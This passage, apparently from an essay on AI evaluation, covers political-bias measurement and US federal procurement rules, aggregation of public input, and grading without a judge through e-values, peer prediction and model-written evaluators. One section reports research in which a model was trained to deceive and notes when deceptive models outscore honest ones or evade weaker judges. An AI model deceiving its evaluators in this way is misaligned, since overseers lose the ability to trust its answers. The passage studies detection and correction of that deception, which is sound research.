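The first two rows show a conflict that better grading can't remove. Anthropic's criterion requires similarly strong evidence on both sides. When the evidence on a factual point is lopsided, a model can meet that criterion only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Anthropic does want Claude to be accurate, but none of the test's three measures covers factual accuracy.

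Expert opinion on rent caps counts against a position more common on the left, and in a pair of essays on whether people have caused most of the recent global warming, it would count against one more common on the right. A designer who grades by expert consensus will therefore sometimes mark down each side, though not necessarily equally often. The designer must also decide who the experts are and what to do when they disagree with each other, as HealthBench's physicians often did.

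### What 10,007 Americans saw

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University used perceived fairness as their standard. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. US respondents compared the answers and judged their political slant without knowing which model had written each one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. Unlike Arena's voters, these people did not select themselves by visiting a site, and Hall describes them as a representative sample.

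*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, followed by xAI's. On average, respondents' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 was the least slanted single model. Respondents saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a left-leaning slant on six and a right-leaning one on three, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

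On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and respondents placed the answer on the left. Google's model gave arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and respondents considered its answer neutral.

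Respondents saw less slant in the answers when the models were instructed to be neutral, and they also rated those answers as better. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". A model trained on such ratings might therefore learn to add cautious phrases to an argument that still favours one side.

### Why the verdicts differ

The survey and Anthropic's test agree about Google but not about xAI:

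| Company | Anthropic's test | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% even-handed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Close to neutral |
| xAI | 96% even-handed (Grok 4) | Second most left-leaning |
| OpenAI | 89% even-handed (GPT-5) | Most left-leaning |

The model versions differ, but the disagreement about xAI persisted with newer versions. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that the political scientists repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, and this time Grok came out as the most left-leaning of all.

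Both results could be right, because they concern different behaviour. Anthropic mostly asks a model to help with a position the user has already chosen, whereas the survey used open questions and let the model choose what to emphasise. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolishing it whenever someone asks for its answer. The survey would detect that slant, but not whether a model helps one side more than the other, because respondents never saw the same model's replies to opposing requests.

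Hall has two more objections to the developers' tests. A model may be unable to detect a bias it acquired in training, and the survey team found that models' ratings of political slant often differed from people's. Hall also thinks the public won't trust companies to grade themselves. The first objection applies less to Anthropic's comparison than one might expect, since Claude graded two competitors above both Claude models and GPT-5's grades were broadly similar. But agreement between the two models wouldn't reveal a bias they share. Hall, who discloses paid work for Meta on unrelated matters, still praises the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic reported all three of its measures for the new model.

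In 2026, The Washington Post asked six leading newer models political questions and got results closer to the survey's. The Decoder reports that most of the models took left-leaning positions, and that GPT-5.5's answers were the most skewed. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers position as conservative, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. OpenAI had measured less bias in GPT-5 than in its predecessors. The Post's result doesn't contradict this, because the two tests used different models and questions, and OpenAI's scale doesn't show how a model compares with its competitors.

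The survey's method relies on perceived neutrality, so it would work badly on questions with clear answers. The survey's own questions depend mainly on values and have no correct answer. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the model replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed this, but a developer who rewarded neutrality on every question would get more such answers.

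### "Unbiased" AI in federal purchasing

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for these models. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

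This matches none of the three definitions in the rent example exactly. Truth-seeking resembles fidelity to evidence, but the rule for developers concerns their intentions. Suppose a model leans left or right only because of the text it learned from. Most Americans might consider it slanted, even though its developer did not intend the slant. An agency would have to decide whether the model counted as a neutral tool.

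OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, oversees how the executive branch carries out the president's policies. A vendor must provide at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores;
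- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, any changes made to satisfy foreign regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB mentions pairs of political prompts as one such test, so Anthropic could submit its scores. But OMB doesn't require a specific test or set a passing score. Each agency decides whether a model complies, and it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance isn't binding for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

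Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the principles but objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. Users' complaints may go only to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation and others had warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing answers that promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The administration kept expanding Grok's use. Anthropic's test rated a version of Grok as even-handed, survey respondents placed Grok on the left, and critics accused it of spreading far-right claims. These findings are compatible, since a model can behave differently in different conversations, but an agency with no prescribed test could cite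 whichever it preferred.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many other agencies, spent 2026 writing the principles into a standard clause. The first draft, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. It also let the government test a vendor's system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops vendors from training their models to pass, but it also means nobody else can check what the government counts as bias. By contrast, anyone can download Anthropic's prompts and dispute them.

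In June GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion from its proposed AI contract clause. Before ending a contract over the principles and charging the vendor for the costs, the government would also have to give the vendor written notice, a chance to correct the problem, and enough information to understand the decision, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting to the revised draft.

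Vendors promise less under the version that took effect on October 19, which drops most of the first draft's language about unbiased AI, including the ban on partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the new standard, which requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions and admit uncertainty. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. But the government can still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA issued the clause as an exception to its existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow. The executive order and OMB's guidance still apply.

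A government is entitled to specify what it buys, as any customer is, but every administration belongs to a party and has a stake in what counts as partisan. A later administration could keep the same wording of the requirement and test for different dogmas. Private users might notice the effects too, if developers change their main model instead of maintaining a separate one for the government.

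### Letting more people decide

One alternative to letting companies or governments define neutrality alone is to ask many more people. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, but it still decides what to do with their comments. Researchers have tried more systematic methods.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries what they wanted from a language model. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check whether a model that pleases Americans also pleases people elsewhere. An answer about gun ownership that seems moderate in Texas, for example, may seem extreme in Japan. Westwood, Grimmer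 and Hall could not compare countries this way because their sample was from the US.

The public can also write the criteria. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles and emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's list. It showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's list and had similar abilities in language and mathematics.

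The case for such methods is strongest when a question depends on values. Economists know more than other people about how rent caps affect supply, but not about how much a stable home is worth compared with a cheaper one. People may also be more willing to accept an answer they dislike if people like them helped set the rules.

PRISM's participants used English and came from an online platform for paid studies, so the project left out most of the world's population. But if a sample matched the world's population, more than a third of it would come from India and China. People in a small country could reasonably object to having their politics described by a standard that hardly any of them had helped to set.

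Someone must also decide how to combine conflicting opinions. The 2023 project used software that sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and favours statements that every group supports. In simplified form, it multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose a larger group makes up 70% of the voters and a smaller one 30%:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All voters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
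| Principle A | 80% | 20% | 62% | 0.16 |
| Principle B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A wins a simple vote, but B wins clearly when the groups' approval rates are multiplied. Multiplying protects the smaller group from being outvoted. It also removes the principles on which the groups disagree most, so the final list may include balance and objectivity without defining what balance requires on abortion or immigration. No other formula would avoid every such problem. Voting theorists have proved this for the related task of combining rankings.

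More fundamentally, popularity may be the wrong standard. A majority can be mistaken about a fact or unfair to a minority, and a model that always reflected majority opinion would have been a poor guide in many periods of history. Neutrality has a similar drawback, because an answer that stays between the existing positions tends to favour the status quo. Hall concedes this and suggests that one option is for companies to offer models with different political outlooks. No company would then impose its values on everyone, but users might pick a model that tells them only what they already believe.

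A more promising approach is for experts to set the standard for facts and the public to judge how fairly a model presents competing values. Hall proposes something similar, with separate tests for factual accuracy, political slant and whether a model can tell questions of fact from questions of value. Facts and values are fairly easy to separate for rent caps, but much harder to separate when someone asks whether a policy is racist. People who agree on the policy's effects may still disagree about what "racist" means, and the choice of definition can decide the answer before any expert looks at the evidence.

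## Attempts to score agents without a judge

Every grader discussed so far, from Arena's voters to the US government, had preferences or interests that could affect the score. Researchers have tried to do without such a grader by measuring the effects of an agent's work, comparing models' answers with one another, and letting a model design the evaluation.

### Betting on a speed-up

Suppose an agent changes a program to make it faster. We can test the change without a judge by timing the old and new versions. But running times vary with the input and with what else the computer is doing, so a few fast runs may be luck. A company whose agent redesigns a web page has the same problem, because it can observe only some users and must estimate the average effect on all of them. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) proposes a way to score an agent when the result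 of every decision is uncertain like this.

The method uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that would average at most 1 if a given hypothesis were true, so a large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis. It is like the amount of money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

Take the hypothesis that the agent's change does nothing. The new version would then be the faster one in half of all paired runs. The gambler suspects that it is faster in 75% of them. Each faster run multiplies the gambler's money by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each slower run multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the change does nothing, both results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. After *n* runs, of which *k* were faster, the e-value is

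*e* = 1.5^*k* × 0.5^(*n* − *k*)

| Faster runs out of ten | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 0.24 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 57.7 |

At fair odds, a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so a threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Nine faster runs out of ten fall just short of this threshold, and ten out of ten easily pass it.

An ordinary significance test with ten planned runs would have accepted nine favorable results, with a p-value of about 0.01. But that test is valid only if the researcher follows the plan. Someone who checks after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good will find far too many false improvements. The limit for e-values holds whenever the researcher stops. This is useful with agents because they choose what to try next after seeing earlier results, and people may shut them down halfway.

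### From single changes to a score

Cho and colleagues define an agent's quality as a weighted sum over its *M* decisions:

*θ** = *c*₁*θ*₁ + *c*₂*θ*₂ + … + *c*_M*θ*_M

Here *θ*ᵢ is 1 if decision *i* was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and *c*ᵢ is its weight. If every weight is 1/*M*, the sum is the share of correct decisions. Nobody observes any *θ*ᵢ, so the method replaces it with two e-values, one against the hypothesis that the decision was correct and one against the hypothesis that it wasn't. Statisticians call this problem null proportion estimation, which means estimating what share of a set of hypotheses is true without determining which ones are.

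A simplified example shows how e-values become a lower bound on the share of changes that are correct. Suppose an agent makes four changes, and the new version is faster in ten, eight, five and three runs out of ten. Each change earns a credit of (*e* − 1)/19, up to a maximum of 1, so an e-value of 20 earns full credit and an e-value of 1 earns nothing. The four credits are 1, 0.28, −0.04 and −0.05. Their average is 0.30, so the lower bound is 30%. The negative credits are necessary because useless changes sometimes earn positive credit by luck, and the negative credits they earn the rest of the time cancel this out on average.

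The upper bound starts at 100% and falls only when there is evidence that a change did not help. In this example it stays at about 100%, because even three faster runs out of ten are weak evidence that a change failed. With ten runs per change, the agent's quality could be anywhere between 30% and 100%.

These bounds are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single one can be wrong. Cho and colleagues therefore also construct confidence sets, which contain the true quality with a chosen probability such as 90%. Agents make this difficult because they react to the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a good change, a false alarm suggests the change was bad, and the agent responds with a harmful "fix". If a statistician tunes the bets separately for each combination of good and bad changes, the confidence set misses the true quality 14.5% of the time instead of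 the intended 10%. With the same bets for every combination, it misses 4.5% of the time.

### Opus and Haiku speed up a library

The case study uses NetworkX, an open-source Python library for analysing networks. Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each had 50 sessions, and in each session the agent had to make one local change that reduced running time. Later changes built on the ones already kept. After all the sessions, a program timed each new version against its predecessor on random networks the agents had never seen. It alternated which version ran first and checked that both produced the same output. For each change, it timed at least 10 pairs of runs and stopped when an e-value reached 100 or when it had timed 150 pairs.

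If a correct change is one that cuts running time by at least 5%, the lower bound on Opus's share of correct changes was about 15%, and the upper bound on Haiku's was 11%. These bounds put Opus ahead of Haiku without anyone grading the code. Both agents made some changes that cut running time by 10% or more, since their 90% confidence sets stayed above zero at that threshold. However, each agent went through the project only once, and Cho and colleagues call the result a case study, not a rigorous comparison.

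Timing the code replaced a grader, but people still made the other choices. They chose running time as the outcome, so a change that made the code faster but unreadable would count as correct. They also set the thresholds, and they gave every change the same weight, so speeding up a function that hardly anyone uses counts as much as speeding up one that runs all day. The agents also influenced their own tests, because the type of random network depended on which part of the library the agent said it was improving.

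The weights can even depend on how the run turned out. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes and keeps six, including the only five that help. It scores 25% if every attempt counts and 83% if only the kept changes count. The statistical guarantees cover both definitions, even if someone chooses between them after seeing the results. They therefore protect a buyer from mistaking noise for improvement, but a seller can still pick the more flattering definition.

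Running time is an external score, though a noisy one. The method therefore extends external scoring to uncertain outcomes, but it helps little with work that has no measurable outcome. To use it on merger briefings, someone would have to choose an outcome, such as the number of unpleasant surprises the board faced after the deal, and then wait for enough deals to close.

### Answers that predict other answers

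An evaluator with no outcome to measure may still have many models' answers to the same question, and the simplest way to use them is to accept the most common one. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried this on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. One reason, given in *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, is that models often make the same mistakes. Discussion among models can make this worse. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of small open models, some groups confidently agreed on false claims after discussion.

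Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses other people's answers more carefully. It pays people for answers that help to predict what others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model is to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads the first model's answer and estimates again. The first model's score is the change:

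score = log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.10, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Every model takes a turn in both roles, and nobody has to know the right answer. The idea is that someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict the solution.

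Honesty is the best strategy only under certain conditions. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers go together, and each expects the others to be honest, none can gain by lying, and no other stable pattern of behaviour earns them higher scores. Real models don't share all their beliefs, so a second theorem instead assumes a large and varied group of participants and experts from the same population. A model can then gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as the group grows. Neither theorem covers models that collude.

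Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores as the signal. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary model judge did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies heavily on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one misleads it badly.

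The correlation between peer prediction scores and actual accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Evaluators most need help in the humanities, where the scores gave almost no information, and need it less in mathematics, where they can often check answers easily by other means.

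The choice of expert also matters. In a test on individual answers, scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, while scores from one with 7 billion had a correlation of −0.16. An ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, but this requires an external score to choose the grader.

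They also varied the number of deceptive models among four participants. With one expert, deceptive models lost points when they were a minority but outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed with three deceptive models.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The original form of peer prediction works only if whoever runs it knows what the participants believe beforehand. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that requirement. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted:

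information score = log (actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 100 people read the merger briefing and say whether it overlooks a serious regulatory risk. Thirty say yes, but all of them had predicted that 15 would. "Yes" scores log(30/15) = 0.69, and "no" scores log(70/85) = −0.19. "Yes" scores higher, although it would lose a majority vote. A second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict carefully.

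Respondents can expect honest answers to score better because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A reader who noticed the risk will expect more "yes" answers than a reader who didn't. The first reader therefore thinks the group as a whole will probably underestimate how many people answer "yes", and so expects "yes" to score better. This argument requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, hold opinions that carry information about each other's opinions, and expect each other to be honest.

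*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the score to train a model to stand by its answers when a user disagrees. The respondents were many samples from one model answering the same true-or-false question, so the assumption of shared starting beliefs was more plausible than usual. After training, the model reversed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers.

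The theory of honest reporting may not explain this success. A simpler scheme that also gives rarer answers a higher reward had the same effect, while two variants designed to reward honesty in small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers explains the result. They also point out that the mechanism elicits what the model believes, which may be wrong. When a belief is false, the training gives the model no incentive to answer differently.

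### Three judges who like long answers

The same limitation applies when agreement between judges is used to decide how good an answer is. Suppose three judges compare pairs of briefings in which the longer one is better exactly half the time. Because they like length, each independently picks the longer briefing in 90% of pairs. Any two of them agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. If the three judges instead recognised quality and each independently picked the better briefing in 90% of pairs, any two of them would also agree in 82% of pairs.

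| | Judges who like length | Judges who recognise quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average peer prediction score | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Better briefing chosen | 50% | 90% |

Peer prediction can't separate the two panels, because each judge's verdict predicts the others equally well in both. Adding one good judge to the first panel doesn't help. That judge's verdicts don't predict those of the other three, so they earn an average score of zero. The only accurate judge therefore ranks last, because the three who like length still earn points by predicting one another.

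The theorems still hold, because these judges honestly report a preference they share. Peer prediction protects against deception but not against shared error, which is a realistic worry with model judges because several of their documented biases appear in many models. Someone could expose the preference by padding a briefing with empty sentences and checking whether the verdicts change. But to use that test, they must already have chosen a criterion under which padding doesn't make a briefing better.

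These methods need neither a gold answer nor a grader whom everyone trusts, but the designer still chooses the questions, the participants and, in peer prediction, the expert. Nobody writes down criteria or weights. Whatever the participants have in common determines which answers earn points, so the designer largely sets the criteria by choosing the participants.

### A model writes its own judges

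A designer can also keep the judge but have a model create it. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system for agents that work through a long series of tasks. Such an agent usually gets no feedback on which tasks it completed correctly, so it can't identify which ones to try again.

In SelfSuite, the agent's own model reads the published policy, the tool descriptions and three sample tasks without solutions. It then writes one to three judges, with their weights, a rule for combining their scores and a pass mark. Some of the judges can veto an attempt. The set of judges then stays fixed. After each attempt, a program looks up the resulting database state and gives it to the judges along with the policy, so they have far more information than Im's first judge did. If an attempt fails, the agent gets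 feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher.

Asgari and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on tau2-bench and on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. In one set of trials, SelfSuite completed 89.5% of tasks, compared with 81.7% for the plain agent. In another, its lead was 6.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. Removing the second attempt lowered SelfSuite's completion rate by 7.8 points, as much as its lead in the first set of trials.

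The verdicts were often badly wrong as grades. In one run on the airline tasks, the judges passed 6% of the agent's work, while 66% passed under the benchmark's own scoring. A judge this strict can still be useful for deciding when to try again, because a false alarm only leads to a second attempt. But anyone who used its verdicts to compare agents would conclude that a fairly good airline agent fails at nearly everything.

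The researchers also simulated an expert who grades ten tasks before the agent starts work. They used six of the grades to propose changes to the judges and the other four to decide whether to accept those changes. This raised the success rate by another 2.0 points. The calibrated judges passed between 67% and 87% of tasks, much closer to the true rates. But they passed between 13% and 53% of failed attempts, depending on the domain, and rejected about a quarter of successful ones. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall pass rate can be close to the true rate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

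We know about these errors only because the benchmarks had gold answers to check the judges against. A company that needed SelfSuite because it had no gold answers could not make this check. In a single run with Claude Opus 4.8 on the telecom tasks, the judges scored failed attempts slightly higher on average than successful ones. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model grade itself is circular. Their precautions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

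### Who evaluates the evaluator?

If a model's evaluator needs checking, so does whatever checks it, and so on. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) went through several steps of this regress. Their system, EvalAgent, reads an agent's code and records of its work, then writes a complete evaluation, including the criteria, the program that applies them and a report. They tested it on AgentEvalBench, a collection of 20 agents for jobs such as planning trips and processing medical documents.

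Ordinary coding assistants wrote poor evaluations. One of them graded travel itineraries by searching for 30 verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent comes with instructions for designing an evaluation, templates and up-to-date software documentation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 65% of its evaluations ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt. The figure was 30% for an assistant that also planned first but lacked these materials, and 17.5% for a single prompt.

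An evaluation can run and still measure the wrong thing, so Claude Opus 4.5 served as a second evaluator and compared EvalAgent's evaluations with the assistants' on five criteria. Zhou and colleagues used their own judgement to set the weights at 30% for the relevance of the measurements, 25% for code quality, and 15% each for the plan, how closely the code followed it, and whether the evaluation did what the user had asked. Against the assistant that planned first, EvalAgent scored 87.5% or 90.0% overall, depending on the model behind it, with a tie counting as half a win. On whether the evaluation did what the user had asked, it scored only 60.0% or 63.8%. Giving that criterion most of the weight would have made EvalAgent's overall lead much smaller.

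Three human experts then checked the second evaluator by comparing 40 pairs of evaluations without knowing which system had written them. Opus 4.5 picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 cases. On individual criteria, it matched them in 150 of 200 verdicts (75%), but in only half of the verdicts on plan quality. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons, apparently counting the same 200 verdicts. If so, a grader that always chose EvalAgent would have matched them more often than Opus did. The experts agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.92, and there were no further checks.

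SelfSuite therefore ended the regress at the gold answers of existing benchmarks, and EvalAgent ended it at the agreement of three experts. Either the gold answers or the experts could be wrong, since Im's annotators disputed some of tau2-bench's gold states, and three experts can share a mistaken preference just as three models can. Nobody tested whether EvalAgent's evaluations give correct verdicts on the agents, only whether they run and whether the experts prefer them.

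In practice, people stop checking when the mistakes another check might find wouldn't justify the effort. This is reasonable as long as each check is much smaller than the work it covers. For example, after three experts compare 40 pairs of evaluations, a company can use the evaluation system thousands of times. Arena similarly uses AutoEval to predict votes, and the predictions are later checked against real ones. But a small check is good evidence only for similar cases. If experts approve a system's evaluations of a trip planner, that doesn't show the system can evaluate an agent whose work the experts couldn't judge themselves.

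When a model designs the evaluator, people don't have to write criteria, set weights or grade each answer. They still choose the tasks, the model and the documents it reads, and for EvalAgent they also wrote the instructions on what a good evaluation contains. Those instructions call for a few essential measurements and discourage long lists. That seems sensible, but the second evaluator's highest-weighted criterion also favours relevant measurements over long lists. Some of EvalAgent's lead may therefore come only from following its designers' idea of a good evaluation.

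## How rankings depend on the evaluator's choices

The size of EvalAgent's lead depended on the weights. Weights can also change which system comes first, as they did with the two merger briefings, but some comparisons survive any choice of weights. Suppose a grader marks briefings by three models out of ten:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
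| Model A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.67 | 7.25 |
| Model B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Model C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 | 5.50 |

B leads with equal weights, but A leads if accuracy counts double. A is two points ahead of B on accuracy, three behind on clarity and level on completeness, so A wins whenever accuracy has more than 1.5 times the weight of clarity. C comes last in both columns and would under any positive weights.

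### Dominance

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Both A and B dominate C. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for accuracy, clarity and completeness, their leads over C are

A − C = 3*w*₁ + 0*w*₂ + 1*w*₃

B − C = 1*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ + 1*w*₃

Neither sum contains a negative term, so no positive weights can put C ahead. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so a designer can make either one win by putting nearly all the weight on the criterion where it leads.

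This gives a partial ranking, with A and B above C and no order between A and B. A lawyer who cares about accuracy and a board member who cares about clarity can both accept it, because it includes only comparisons that hold for every choice of positive weights. Some other ways of combining marks are also consistent with it. If a designer scores each model by its lowest mark, A and C tie at 5, but C still does not rank ahead.

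Dominance depends on the list of criteria. If C costs a tenth as much as the others and price is a criterion, nothing dominates C any more. Few models are dominated when the list is long. If two equally good models had independent scores on each criterion, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three criteria and 0.2% of the time with ten. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than that, but a rubric with 30 criteria will still leave many pairs unordered. People can rank more of these pairs by agreeing on a range of weights. If the lawyer and the board member both agree that accuracy matters at least twice as much as clarity, A beats B for both of them, even if they never agree on exact weights.

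### Criteria as voters

A designer could try to avoid weights by letting each criterion vote. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case in which this fails. Three older models answered questions on formal logic from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, and three measures ranked them as follows:

| | Accuracy | Time taken | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
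| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model the designer ranks first, another beats it on two of the three measures. Condorcet described the same kind of cycle among human voters in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of models and measures and found at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. But across all the combinations they tested, majority voting among the measures gave a coherent ranking 94% of the time, and 81% of the time when the measures were time, length and a single measure of accuracy.

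Counting the votes in a cleverer way doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a coherent ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter puts one candidate above another, so does the result.
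- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on who else is standing.
- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.

In a benchmark, the models are the candidates, and the criteria or tasks are the voters. Majority voting violates the second condition. Many benchmarks instead count how often each model beats the others, which violates the fourth. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show how with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins:

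| | Order before | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three tasks | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two tasks | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q tie with 10 wins each and R has 7. After S is added, Q has 19 wins, P has 16, S has 10 and R has 9. S is worse than Q on all nine tasks, so no one would choose it over Q, yet adding it puts Q ahead of P. Arena's rating formula would also put Q ahead, because it ranks models by total wins when every pair meets equally often.

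Gordienko and colleagues found this in real data too. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus placed above GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. This pushed Claude down a place on time but not GPT-3.5, which moved ahead of Claude overall. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

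### When Arrow's theorem does not apply

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings and ignore how far apart the scores are, so it doesn't apply to an average of numerical scores. In the first table, A averages 6.67 and B averages 7.00 whether or not C takes part, so adding or removing C can't change their order.

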